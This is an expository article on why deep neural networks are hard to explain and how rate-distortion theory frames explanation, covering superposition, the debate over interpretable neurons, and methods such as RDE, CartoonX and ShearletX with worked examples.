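# The limits of explaining deep neural networks, and what rate-distortion theory says about them

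## Background: black boxes, explanations and lossy compression

Deep neural networks are the computer models behind most current artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots. Each network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic, and anyone who has its numbers can rerun every step. Yet the people who build large networks mostly cannot explain, in terms a person could follow, why a network gives a particular output. Such a network is called a black box because people can observe its outputs but cannot explain its workings. An explanation is a description, usually much shorter than the network, meant to help someone understand or predict what the network does. Because it is shorter, it nearly always leaves something out. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that Claude Shannon founded to deal with lossy compression, provides a way to study how much an explanation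 of a given length must leave out.

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as a function that multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, subtracts a constant $b$ (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed curve $\rho$, the activation function:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \rho\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i - b\right)$$

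The most common choice of $\rho$ is the ReLU, $\max\{0,x\}$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons side by side form a layer, each layer feeds the next, and a deep network has many layers. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it computes for a given input. To train a network, a developer chooses the number of layers and neurons and collects examples with known answers. An algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases (together, the parameters) to reduce the average error, using a small random batch of examples each time. The developer then tests the network on examples held back from training.

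Some networks can be understood in a few minutes by reading their weights. Kutyniok (2021), in *Can We Open the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks?*, draws one with three inputs, each either 0 or 1. Its first layer computes $a = \max\{0, x_1+x_2-1\}$ and $c = \max\{0, 1-x_3\}$, and its output is $1 - \max\{0, 1-a-c\}$. Putting in zeros and ones shows that $a$ is 1 only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, that $c$ is 1 only when $x_3$ is 0, and that the output is 1 when either $a$ or $c$ is 1. So the network computes "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or not $x_3$". Reading the weights doesn't work for large networks, for at least four reasons.

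### Why access to the weights is not enough

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) notes that current language models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Reading a trillion of them at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls this opacity in practice, meaning that even a person competent to understand the machine cannot go through all of it. But size is not an obstacle if a much shorter description is adequate, as with a multiplication table of a trillion entries, which can be explained in one line.

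A second reason is that the parameters interact non-linearly. If every neuron only multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results, any stack of layers would collapse into a single layer, and each input would have one fixed effect on the output. The ReLU lets an input's effect vary with the other inputs. In the three-input network, switching $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, which is one of their four possible settings, so we can't say what $x_1$ does without specifying the other two. Twenty ReLU neurons allow about a million combinations of on and off (not all of which need occur), and the network follows a different linear rule within each combination.

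The third reason concerns where a network keeps its concepts. A reader would like each neuron to stand for one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for the names of cities in one text, for dates in another and for pieces of computer code in a third. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The best-known account of why polysemantic neurons exist is superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons, so that no concept has a neuron to itself. (The literature calls these stored concepts features.)

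*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and only two dimensions to hold them. One arrangement that works is to place the colours at 120 degrees to one another:

- red at $(1, 0)$
- green at $(-0.5, 0.87)$
- blue at $(-0.5, -0.87)$

The network checks for a colour by multiplying the stored pair of numbers, entry by entry, by that colour's pair, adding the two products and applying the ReLU. When only red is present, the sums for red, green and blue are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so two neurons recover all three values exactly. When red and green are both present, each comes back at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and every output is 0. The scheme therefore needs the two conditions that *From Approximation to Emergence* gives: few features are active at once, and the network can tolerate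 some interference. Neither neuron can be interpreted alone, since the first is positive for red and has the same negative value for green and blue.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. In one set-up, the networks had to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions, while the experimenters varied how rarely each feature appeared. They found a phase change, in which superposition sets in abruptly as conditions shift. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger, sparser network in which every neuron has one meaning. If this is right, the first step towards explaining a polysemantic network makes its description longer.

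The amount of superposition in real networks came into dispute on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire publicly challenged the view that networks are tangled, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, the early image model that supplied the field's standard examples. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

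Comparing architectures gives more telling evidence. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that with later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If that holds up, much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1 came from its architecture and from weak tools for studying it. Superposition could still occur in other models, because the arithmetic of the three colours is sound whatever InceptionV1 does. *Toy Models of Superposition* reported that some neurons are clean, but that clean ones seem rare in large language models. Cammarata disagrees about language models and claims that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, an interpretability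 researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this stretches the word "readable" too far.

The last reason is that no designer's specification exists. A programmer who writes a payroll system knows what each part is for, and usually leaves names and comments behind. Training leaves no such record, because it minimises the error on the examples without specifying how the network should arrive at its answers. In *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, Ted Sumers, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant rather than putting up a building. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* goes further and infers that such systems will often be opaque in principle, because they form their own models of patterns in the data. That inference seems too quick, since it may still be possible to write an explanation that nobody has written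 down.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, replying to Cammarata in October 2026, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The figure is better read as a rough judgement than a measurement, because the field has no agreed unit for understanding. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reaches a similar verdict, reporting that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests supporters of its approach can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Hilton and Cammarata may disagree less than they appear to, because researchers could label every neuron and still understand almost nothing about how the neurons work together. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

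### Opacity and secrecy

People also call a system opaque when its owner won't show it to them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this shallow opacity and treats it as a matter of power. The paper uses "standard opacity" for opacity that comes from the method of processing, and the four reasons above mostly belong to this kind. It adds "deep opacity", which concerns what information the data contain and whether that assessment would still hold with new methods or more data.

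Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy but does not make the model easy to understand. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, one of the language models that Cammarata audited, but finding out what its neurons do still took a research project. Developers have the same problem with their own models, even though nothing about those models is kept secret from them. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the makers of leading systems admit they cannot fully control those systems because they do not fully understand them.

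The two kinds of opacity can overlap. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that whoever deploys an algorithm also chose it, and so controls how opaque it is. A lender or public agency may find an inscrutable model convenient because its decisions are harder to challenge. The paper advises against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, and says useful disclosures are often feasible even for algorithms nobody can explain.

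### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs. For the three-input network, "the output is 1 because $x_3$ is 0" is local, and "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or not $x_3$" is global. Kutyniok gives the example of a job applicant whom a neural network has rejected. The applicant wants a local explanation. A regulator who wonders whether the same network treats women and men alike needs something closer to a global explanation, which even many local explanations may not provide.

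They also differ in origin, since an explanation may come after training or be part of the model from the start. Most of the familiar methods for single decisions come after. Kutyniok's 2021 lecture lists several:

- Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel of an image by the square of the output's rate of change with respect to that pixel.
- LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input.
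- SHAP divides the output among the input features by a rule from game theory.

Explanation methods need not agree, because they measure different things. Kutyniok remarks that sensitivity analysis finds the pixels whose change would make a picture look more or less like a cat, not the pixels that make it a cat. Global explanations can also be produced after training, for instance by fitting a small decision tree to a network's outputs.

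The alternative is to train a model that people can read. A short scoring rule is the oldest example, and *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* describes newer frameworks that build interpretability into the training of AI models. A readable model can serve as its own complete explanation, but it may perform worse than the black box it replaces. Adding an explanation after training doesn't affect performance, but the explanation describes the model less accurately. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that the difference in performance is often small, and cites a study of machine learning in public policy. That is plausible for predictions from a table of a few dozen columns, but it has little bearing on chatbots, since nobody has a readable model that writes working software.

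### Shannon's function and a thousand coin flips

Lossy compression saves space by accepting errors. An MP3 file leaves out frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and a JPEG leaves out colour variations that the eye hardly notices; both examples come from Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*. The length of the description is its rate. The error that remains after someone rebuilds the original from the description is its distortion. Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate at which the distortion can stay below a chosen limit. In the notation of Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, it is

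$$R(D_0) = \inf_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\, D_0} I(x;\hat{x})$$

Here $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version and $d$ the chosen measure of error. The mutual information $I(x;\hat{x})$ is the number of bits that the rebuilt version carries about the original. The infimum is over all ways of turning originals into rebuilt versions that keep the average error at most $D_0$.

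A fair coin is the simplest case. Someone flips it many times and wants to send the record to a friend, and distortion is the share of flips the friend gets wrong. The answer, for error rates up to one half, is

$$R(D) = 1 - H(D), \qquad H(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

in bits per flip, where $H$ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event that happens with probability $D$. The argument is short. Before any message arrives, the friend is one full bit uncertain about each flip. Once the friend holds a rebuilt flip, the only remaining doubt is whether it is wrong. If errors occur with probability at most $D$, that doubt amounts to at most $H(D)$ bits. So the message must have removed at least $1-H(D)$ bits of doubt. Shannon's theorem supplies the other half: codes that handle long stretches of flips together can come as close to this limit as anyone likes.

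The table compares the limit with the obvious way to save space, which is to copy part of the record and let the friend guess the rest.

| Errors allowed in 1,000 flips | Bits needed when copying part and guessing the rest | Smallest possible number of bits (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 980 | 919 |
| 11% | 780 | 500 |
| 25% | 500 | 189 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The saving is far from proportional to the errors allowed. Tolerating 11% errors halves the message, and tolerating 25% cuts it by about four fifths. Even a crude code can beat copying. The sender splits the record into groups of three flips and sends one bit per group, giving the majority side, which the friend writes down three times. On average, one group in four is unanimous and is reproduced perfectly, and each of the others contains one mistake, so a quarter of all flips are wrong. This takes 333 bits,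 against 500 for copying. Longer groups and better codes can bring the number down towards 189, the lower limit for that error rate.

Suppose instead that the coin is lopsided and lands heads only 11% of the time. An exact record of 1,000 flips then takes about 500 bits, and a friend who accepts errors in 11% of the flips needs no message at all, because guessing tails every time is that accurate. How far something compresses depends on how much regularity it has, and a fair coin has none. Much of the argument over whether deep networks are unexplainable is about how much regularity they have. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, for example, suggests that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

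Or suppose the friend only wants to know how many heads came up. Ten bits can encode any number from 0 to 1,000, so a fair-coin record that took 1,000 bits now takes ten, without any error. Fewer bits are enough because the definition of an error has changed. A claim that a network cannot be explained in fewer than a given number of bits therefore means little without a measure of distortion.

### Four things to compress

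"Explaining a network" can mean compressing any of four objects. The first is a single input, where the aim is to find the few features that determine the output, as in the rate-distortion explanation method of 2019. The second is the input-output function, which maps every possible input to the model's output. The third is an activation, and the fourth is the computation, meaning the steps by which the network gets from input to output.

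| Object | What the rate usually counts | What the distortion measures |
|---|---|---|
| An input | features kept | change in the output when the other features are random |
| The input-output function | bits, or the size of a simpler model | disagreement with the network's answers |
| An activation | active entries from a learned dictionary | gap between the activation and its rebuilt version |
| The computation | parts of the network kept, or bits | change in behaviour when the account replaces the network |

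Only some of these are rate-distortion problems in Shannon's strict sense, which concerns averages over a random source and counts bits. In the others, researchers still look for the shortest description within an error limit, but they change the units. Mencattini and colleagues, who work on activations, call the number of active dictionary entries and the mean squared error the "natural analogues" of Shannon's rate and distortion. They imagine a sender and a receiver who agree on the dictionary beforehand, so it adds nothing to the rate. Explanations between people also rely on shared knowledge, since "odd number of ones" is a short message only to someone who already knows what "odd" means.

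Conklin and colleagues apply rate-distortion theory differently, treating the network itself as the compressor. They measure how much information a language model's activations keep about its input text, and find that training first increases this information and then slowly reduces it towards the amount needed to predict the next words. This result sets no limit on how briefly someone could describe the model, because it concerns only how the model compresses text.

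The four objects have different limits, and a low limit for one doesn't imply a low limit for the others. Suppose a network has twenty yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. One sentence describes the entire function, but no single decision has a short explanation in terms of its inputs. If any nineteen are fixed and the last is chosen at random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Now suppose a network has twenty-one inputs and outputs 1 whenever the first is on, and otherwise looks up its answer in a table filled in at random. For half of all input combinations, the first input alone determines the output, but an exact description of the function needs about a million bits because the table has $2^{20}$ random entries.

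Two networks can also compute the same function in different ways. We can change the three-input network by keeping $a$, replacing $c$ with $x_3$ itself, and making the output $1 - \max\{0, x_3 - a\}$. The new network gives the same answer as the old one on all eight inputs, but it has no neuron for "not $x_3$". The formula "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or not $x_3$" therefore describes the output of both networks with zero distortion, but it would be wrong as an account of the steps inside the new one.

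## Explaining one decision by the inputs that fix it

The simplest of the four objects to compress is a single input. Suppose a classifier has labelled a picture of a handwritten digit as a six, and we want to know which pixels determined that label. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made this question precise. Under its definition, a set of pixels determines the label if the classifier's score stays nearly constant when those pixels keep their values and random values replace all the others. The paper's method for finding small sets of this kind is called rate-distortion explanation (RDE). In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi had already searched for masks that delete as much of an image as possible. RDE added a formal definition of relevance, whereas earlier work had mostly compared explanations with people's intuitions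 about which pixels should matter.

### Distortion and rate for one input

The classifier is a function $\Phi$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Someone proposes a set $S$ of features to keep. The obfuscated input $y$ has the same values as $x$ on $S$, and everywhere else it has random values from a reference distribution $\mathcal{V}$. The expected distortion of $S$ is half the average squared change in the score:

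$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{V}_S}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_S$ is the distribution of $y$. The rate is the number of features in $S$, and the rate-distortion function is the size of the smallest set that meets a limit $\epsilon$ on the distortion:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S)\le\epsilon\}$$

Keeping every feature always gives zero distortion, so the question is how much smaller a set will do.

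A simple example is the function $\Phi$ = "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)", which has four yes-or-no inputs. The decision to explain is why $\Phi$ outputs 1 when all four inputs are on. The reference distribution is a fair coin flip for each bit. Because the output is always 0 or 1, $D(S)$ is half the probability that the obfuscated input gives 0. If $S$ is empty, each pair has at least one bit off with probability 3/4, so the output is 0 with probability 9/16.

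| Features kept | Chance that the output changes | $D(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9/16 | 9/32 |
| {1} | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| {1, 3} | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| {1, 2} or {3, 4} | 0 | 0 |

So $R(\epsilon)$ is 2 for any limit below 3/16, 1 from 3/16 up to 9/32, and 0 for any higher limit. The set {1, 3} is never the best choice, because another set of the same size has zero distortion.

How much a feature reduces the distortion depends on which other features are already in the set. Once $x_1$ is fixed, adding $x_2$ removes all the remaining distortion (3/16), while adding $x_3$ removes only 1/16. No single relevance number for $x_3$ could express this dependence. SHAP divides the output among the features, and by symmetry it must give all four inputs the same share (9/64 each, a quarter of the 9/16 by which the output exceeds its average). This division is fair, but it doesn't show that $x_1$ is paired with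 $x_2$.

The example also has two explanations that are equally good under the definition. Someone who hears only "because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on" has learned something true, but might wrongly conclude that $x_3$ and $x_4$ don't matter, or that the output needed $x_1$. A relevant set is enough for the output but may not be necessary for it. Here, if we switch $x_1$ off, the output stays at 1 because $x_3$ and $x_4$ are still on.

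### From sets to scores

An image of 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ subsets, and Macdonald and colleagues prove that even finding a roughly smallest one is intractable in the worst case. They therefore relaxed the problem. Each feature gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of being in or out, and the obfuscated input becomes a blend of the original and the noise:

$$y = s\odot x + (1-s)\odot n, \qquad n\sim\mathcal{V}$$

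where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The sum of the scores, $\lVert s\rVert_1$, replaces the size of the set, and the method looks for scores that minimise

$$D(s) + \lambda\lVert s\rVert_1.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of score. Small changes in the scores now make small changes in the objective, so gradient descent can be used for the search, though it may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

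The penalised problem, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each kept feature, can skip parts of the rate-distortion function. In the four-bit example, if each feature is either kept or dropped, the objective is 9/32 for keeping nothing, $3/16+\lambda$ for keeping one feature, and $2\lambda$ for keeping a good pair. Keeping nothing is best when $\lambda$ is above 9/64, and keeping the pair is best when $\lambda$ is below 9/64. Keeping one feature is never best, even though $R(\epsilon)$ is 1 for a range of distortion limits $\epsilon$.

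Fractional scores can also mislead. Suppose all four bits have a score of 1/2, meaning that we keep each one with probability 1/2. The scores add up to 2, as they do for {1, 2}, but the distortion is 49/512, or about 0.1, instead of zero. So a heat map that averages two perfect explanations, here {1, 2} and {3, 4}, can be worse than either.

The search also needs a quick way to compute the distortion, which splits into a squared bias and a variance:

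$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}[\Phi(y)]$$

The mean and variance of the output are therefore enough. We could estimate both by running the network on many random inputs. Macdonald and colleagues instead used assumed density filtering, which passes means and variances through the network layer by layer:

1. At the input, feature $i$ has mean $s_i x_i + (1-s_i)m_i$ and variance $(1-s_i)^2 v_i$, where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean and variance of the reference distribution.
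2. In the linear part of a layer, means go through the weights and biases like ordinary values. If we treat the neurons as uncorrelated, each new variance is the sum of the incoming variances, each times its squared weight.
3. At the ReLU, the method assumes that the incoming value is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $f$ and $F$ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and $\eta=\mu/\sigma$, the outgoing mean is $\sigma f(\eta)+\mu F(\eta)$. The outgoing variance is $\mu\sigma f(\eta)+(\sigma^2+\mu^2)F(\eta)$ minus the square of that mean.
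4. The method then treats the result as Gaussian again, which it isn't, and goes on to the next layer.

The four-bit function gives some idea of the error. One small network for it computes $a=\max\{0,x_1+x_2-1\}$ and $c=\max\{0,x_3+x_4-1\}$, then outputs $1-\max\{0,1-a-c\}$. When all four bits are random, the sum inside $a$ has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the ReLU rule estimates the mean of $a$ as 0.28. The true mean is 0.25, because $a$ is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. At the output, the estimated distortion is 0.24, and the exact value is 0.28. With inputs {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} fixed, the estimates are 0.14, 0.08 and 0.01, against exact values of 0.19, 0.125 and 0. The estimates are inaccurate but in the right order, which is mostly what a search for the best set needs. In a deep network, errors can build up over more layers, and correlations between neurons add to them. A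 second version of the method keeps some of these correlations by using a low-rank approximation.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, and STL-10, a collection of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Their networks classified 99% of test images correctly on MNIST and 93.5% on STL-10. The reference distribution was a Gaussian fitted to the training images. They compared RDE with seven established methods. Three were sensitivity analysis, LIME and SHAP. The other four (SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition) work backwards from the output through the network's layers.

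Each of these methods ranks the pixels, so the same test works for all of them. The test starts from a completely random image, restores the original pixels in order of rank, and tracks how quickly the score returns to its original value. The resulting curve approximates the rate-distortion function from above, because a different set of equally many pixels may give less distortion. The reported curves are averages over 50 images from each dataset, five per class, with 512 random fillings per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10.

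On MNIST, distortion fell fastest for RDE. In an image of a six, RDE marked an area near the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, RDE had the lowest distortion at low rates, when the test had restored few pixels, but not always at higher rates. According to the paper, this is because RDE picks out a few highly relevant features and isn't designed to rank the rest. That seems right, since a feature with a score of zero isn't ranked.

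The comparison somewhat favours RDE, because every method is scored on the quantity that RDE is designed to minimise. Sensitivity analysis, for instance, measures the effect of small changes in a pixel and was not designed to find sufficient sets. Fifty images is also a small sample. Still, RDE's lead wasn't guaranteed, because its search relied on the approximate means and variances, while the test used actual random images.

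*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) offers a fairly simple remedy for the weakness at high rates. It replaces the penalty weight $\lambda$ with a limit, minimising $D(s)$ while the scores add up to at most $k$. In the four-bit example, a limit of one forces a solution at the rate that no value of $\lambda$ could reach. The paper uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which at each step calculates how fast the distortion would fall as each score rises. It then moves the current scores part of the way towards a list with 1 for the $k$ features whose scores would reduce distortion fastest and 0 for the rest.

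A solution for one budget had low distortion at that budget but did less well at other budgets. The multi-rate version therefore solves the problem for many budgets (from 2,000 to 50,000 on STL-10, where each image consists of 150,528 numbers) and averages the scores. It beat the original RDE at every rate on STL-10. Another version searches for the best ranking directly and did best on MNIST. It uses a table of $n^2$ entries for $n$ features, which is about 600,000 entries for an MNIST image but 23 billion for an STL-10 image, and it was not run on STL-10.

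### How much of this is Shannon's theory

The Frank–Wolfe paper explains the link to compression with a story. Alice wants to convey to Bob that a network classifies her picture as a monkey. Bob has the same network but not the picture, and Alice may send him only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the network, so Alice's best choice is the pixels that mattered most to the prediction.

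This is a kind of lossy compression, but it differs from the problem Shannon solved because RDE works on one fixed picture instead of a random source. A fixed picture has no uncertainty to reduce, so its mutual information with anything is zero.

RDE also measures the rate in features instead of bits. Suppose Alice sends Bob 50 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Telling him which 50 takes about 264 bits, and sending their values at eight bits each takes another 400. But if the pixels fill a block five high and ten wide, and Bob knows to expect such a block, Alice needs only nine bits to tell him which of the 456 possible positions it occupies. RDE gives both sets a rate of 50, although a person would also find the block much easier to take in than 50 scattered pixels.

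Bob's part is restricted as well. Shannon lets the receiver reconstruct the message in any way that helps, but Bob must fill the gaps with noise, even where the neighbouring pixels make the missing ones obvious. If Bob only wanted the network's answer, Alice could send it in four bits, since there are ten digits. RDE rules this out by requiring the message to consist of pieces of the input. This makes the message an explanation and not just an answer, but it also means that $R(\epsilon)$ is a limit only for messages of this kind. RDE uses Shannon's trade-off curve without his theorem, which covers every possible code, so a high $R(\epsilon)$ in pixels leaves open whether a much shorter explanation exists in terms of something other than pixels.

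### Explanations in other units

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, made the vocabulary a free choice. They write the input as $x=f(h_1,\dots,h_k)$, where the $h_i$ can be pixels, the frequencies of a sound or the buildings on a map, and $f$ assembles them into something the model can process. The mask then acts on the components:

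$$y = f\big(s\odot h + (1-s)\odot v\big), \qquad v\sim\mathcal{V}_s$$

The measure of distortion can also be chosen to suit the task, so the method works for models that predict quantities instead of classes. Besides the relaxation with a penalty $\lambda$, they describe two other ways to search. One treats each mask entry as a coin flip and adjusts its probability, which avoids half-kept features. The other, matching pursuit, repeatedly adds the component that lowers the distortion most. In the four-bit example, it would take any one bit and then its partner. It has to test every remaining component at each step, so it suits small $k$ or very short explanations.

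Kolek and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that identifies instruments from short recordings of single notes. A Fourier transform describes each recording by a magnitude and a phase at every frequency. They let the mask switch the entire magnitude spectrum or the entire phase spectrum on or off, and optimised it over all the samples of each instrument. Phase had an importance of at least 0.999 for eight of the ten instrument families. Guitars scored 0 for magnitude, while strings scored 1 for magnitude and 0 for phase. Mallet instruments scored low on both (0.005 and 0.217), but this does not mean that the classifier needs neither to recognise them. Kolek and colleagues attribute the low scores to $\lambda$, which was so high relative to the distortion that dropping both spectra gave a lower value of the objective. The same thing happens in the four-bit example when $\lambda$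 is above 9/64.

For these recordings, a trained network filled in the dropped parts with plausible sound. *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) had introduced this approach to RDE because random noise may produce inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. Researchers still disagree about what should fill the gaps.

The other new case was a model that estimates radio signal strength across a city from the positions of transmitters, an incomplete map of the buildings and some measurements. In one example the map lacked a building, but the model still predicted its radio shadow. Matching pursuit over buildings and measurements selected low readings in the shadow, where the signal should have been strong with nothing in the way. The result depended on how the dropped measurements were filled in. When a simpler model supplied all of them, the search selected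 the inputs that lowered the estimated signal. When it supplied only 2.5% of them, high readings just in front of the missing building also became influential, apparently because they kept the model from drawing the building too large.

### CartoonX and ShearletX

Pixel-based explanations of images are jittery and full of scattered dots. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) applies RDE to wavelets instead and calls the result CartoonX. A wavelet transform describes an image by its average brightness and by differences between neighbouring areas at several scales. For a row of eight pixels, the simplest system, the Haar wavelets, stores the overall average, the difference between the two halves, the difference between the two quarters in each half, and the difference between the two pixels in each quarter. If the pixel values are 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9,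 9, 9, only the first two of these eight numbers are non-zero. Wherever the step falls, at most four are non-zero, while a pixel mask has to keep all eight pixels to preserve the row. Wavelets therefore need few non-zero numbers to describe smooth areas and many to describe fine detail.

CartoonX starts with a mask that keeps every coefficient. At each of 2,000 steps, it adds noise in proportion to what the mask drops, turns the result back into an image, runs the classifier, and adjusts the mask to lower the sum of the distortion and a penalty on the coefficients kept. The noise matches the mean and spread of the image's own coefficients at each scale. The explanation is the greyscale image that remains after masking, which looks like a blurred cartoon with a few sharp parts. Keeping a part sharp takes more coefficients and so raises the penalty, which means that whatever stays sharp should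 have mattered to the classifier. In a picture labelled "basketball", the player and the basket stayed sharp and the crowd became blurred.

Wavelet-based image compression keeps the largest coefficients because they do the most to preserve the picture. CartoonX works in much the same way, but keeps the coefficients that do the most to preserve the model's output.

Kolek and colleagues tested CartoonX on 100 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they kept the most relevant coefficients and randomised the rest, distortion fell faster at low rates for CartoonX than for methods that rank pixels. CartoonX also had lower distortion and a sparser mask than RDE on pixels at every sparsity penalty they tried. The rates are not quite comparable, since one counts wavelet coefficients and the other counts pixels. But keeping random wavelet coefficients was no more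 efficient than keeping random pixels, so the advantage comes from choosing the right coefficients. CartoonX was slower, taking 45.10 seconds per explanation, against 34.09 for pixel RDE and 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

The choice of units can change the content of an explanation as well as its look. For one photograph of a snail, pixel RDE marked the inner shell and part of the head, while CartoonX kept the shell without the head. Both can be right, just as {1, 2} and {3, 4} are both right in the four-bit example. Even if the shell alone is enough, the head may still be useful to the classifier.

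CartoonX is most striking when it explains misclassified images. A network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX image the man seems to hold a baby. A photograph of a dog on a leopard-patterned chair got the label "Egyptian cat", and in the explanation, parts of the chair joined to the dog's head look like a cat's body. These explanations are appealing, but a person has to see the baby or the cat, and the distortion only measures how well the classifier's score is preserved. The paper also shows failed explanations that nobody could make sense of. It notes that the network may have relied on something people can't interpret, and low distortion can't distinguish that from a poor explanation.

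Some of the blur is an artefact of CartoonX's penalty, which is almost zero for large smooth areas. These areas can therefore stay in the explanation even if the classifier ignores them. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) removed them by adding a second penalty on the total brightness that remains in the image itself. It also replaced wavelets with shearlets, which are long, thin and tilted at various angles, so it takes fewer of them to trace an edge. This method is called ShearletX, and the version with the new penalty but ordinary wavelets is called WaveletX.

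They also dealt with a deeper problem. A mask that can keep any set of pixels can form a pattern that was never in the photograph. In one of their examples, such a mask produced a false barn and so kept the label "barn". They proved that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in a continuous image. As the scale gets finer, the coefficients shrink slowly at an edge and fast elsewhere. Multiplying them by the bounded entries of a mask can't slow that shrinking, so no smooth place can become an edge. A similar theorem covers wavelets. Neither theorem would prevent the armchair cat, though, since a mask can also make a new picture by removing some edges and leaving others.

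Real images consist of pixels, so the theorem was checked with a hallucination score. This is the number of edge pixels in the explanation that were not edges in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. A second measure, the conciseness-preciseness score, divides the share of the class probability retained after masking by the share of the image's information retained. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. This score can overrate tiny explanations, because one that keeps 30% of the probability with 1% of the information would score 30.

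On 500 ImageNet images, ShearletX had higher conciseness-preciseness scores than WaveletX and smooth pixel masks under all three measures of information. It created slightly more false edges than smooth masks, which create almost none, and far fewer than free pixel masks. Yet free masks scored highest when information was measured by entropy, which is a good reason not to rely on that score alone. ShearletX took 54.26 seconds per image, against 7.99 for WaveletX and 11.61 for smooth masks, mainly because an image of 65,536 pixels has about 3.2 million shearlet positions to mask. Identifying one of those positions takes 22 bits, compared with 16 for a pixel, so a mask with fewer active terms isn't shorter in bits by the same proportion.

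### Later variants

Other researchers have applied parts of the approach to new kinds of data. *Zorro* (2021) explains networks that process graphs by selecting nodes and features, using a fidelity measure based on rate-distortion theory. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) computes attributions on wavelets for sounds, images and three-dimensional volumes. *RW-Net* (2025) uses RDE and wavelets inside a classifier of three-dimensional point clouds.

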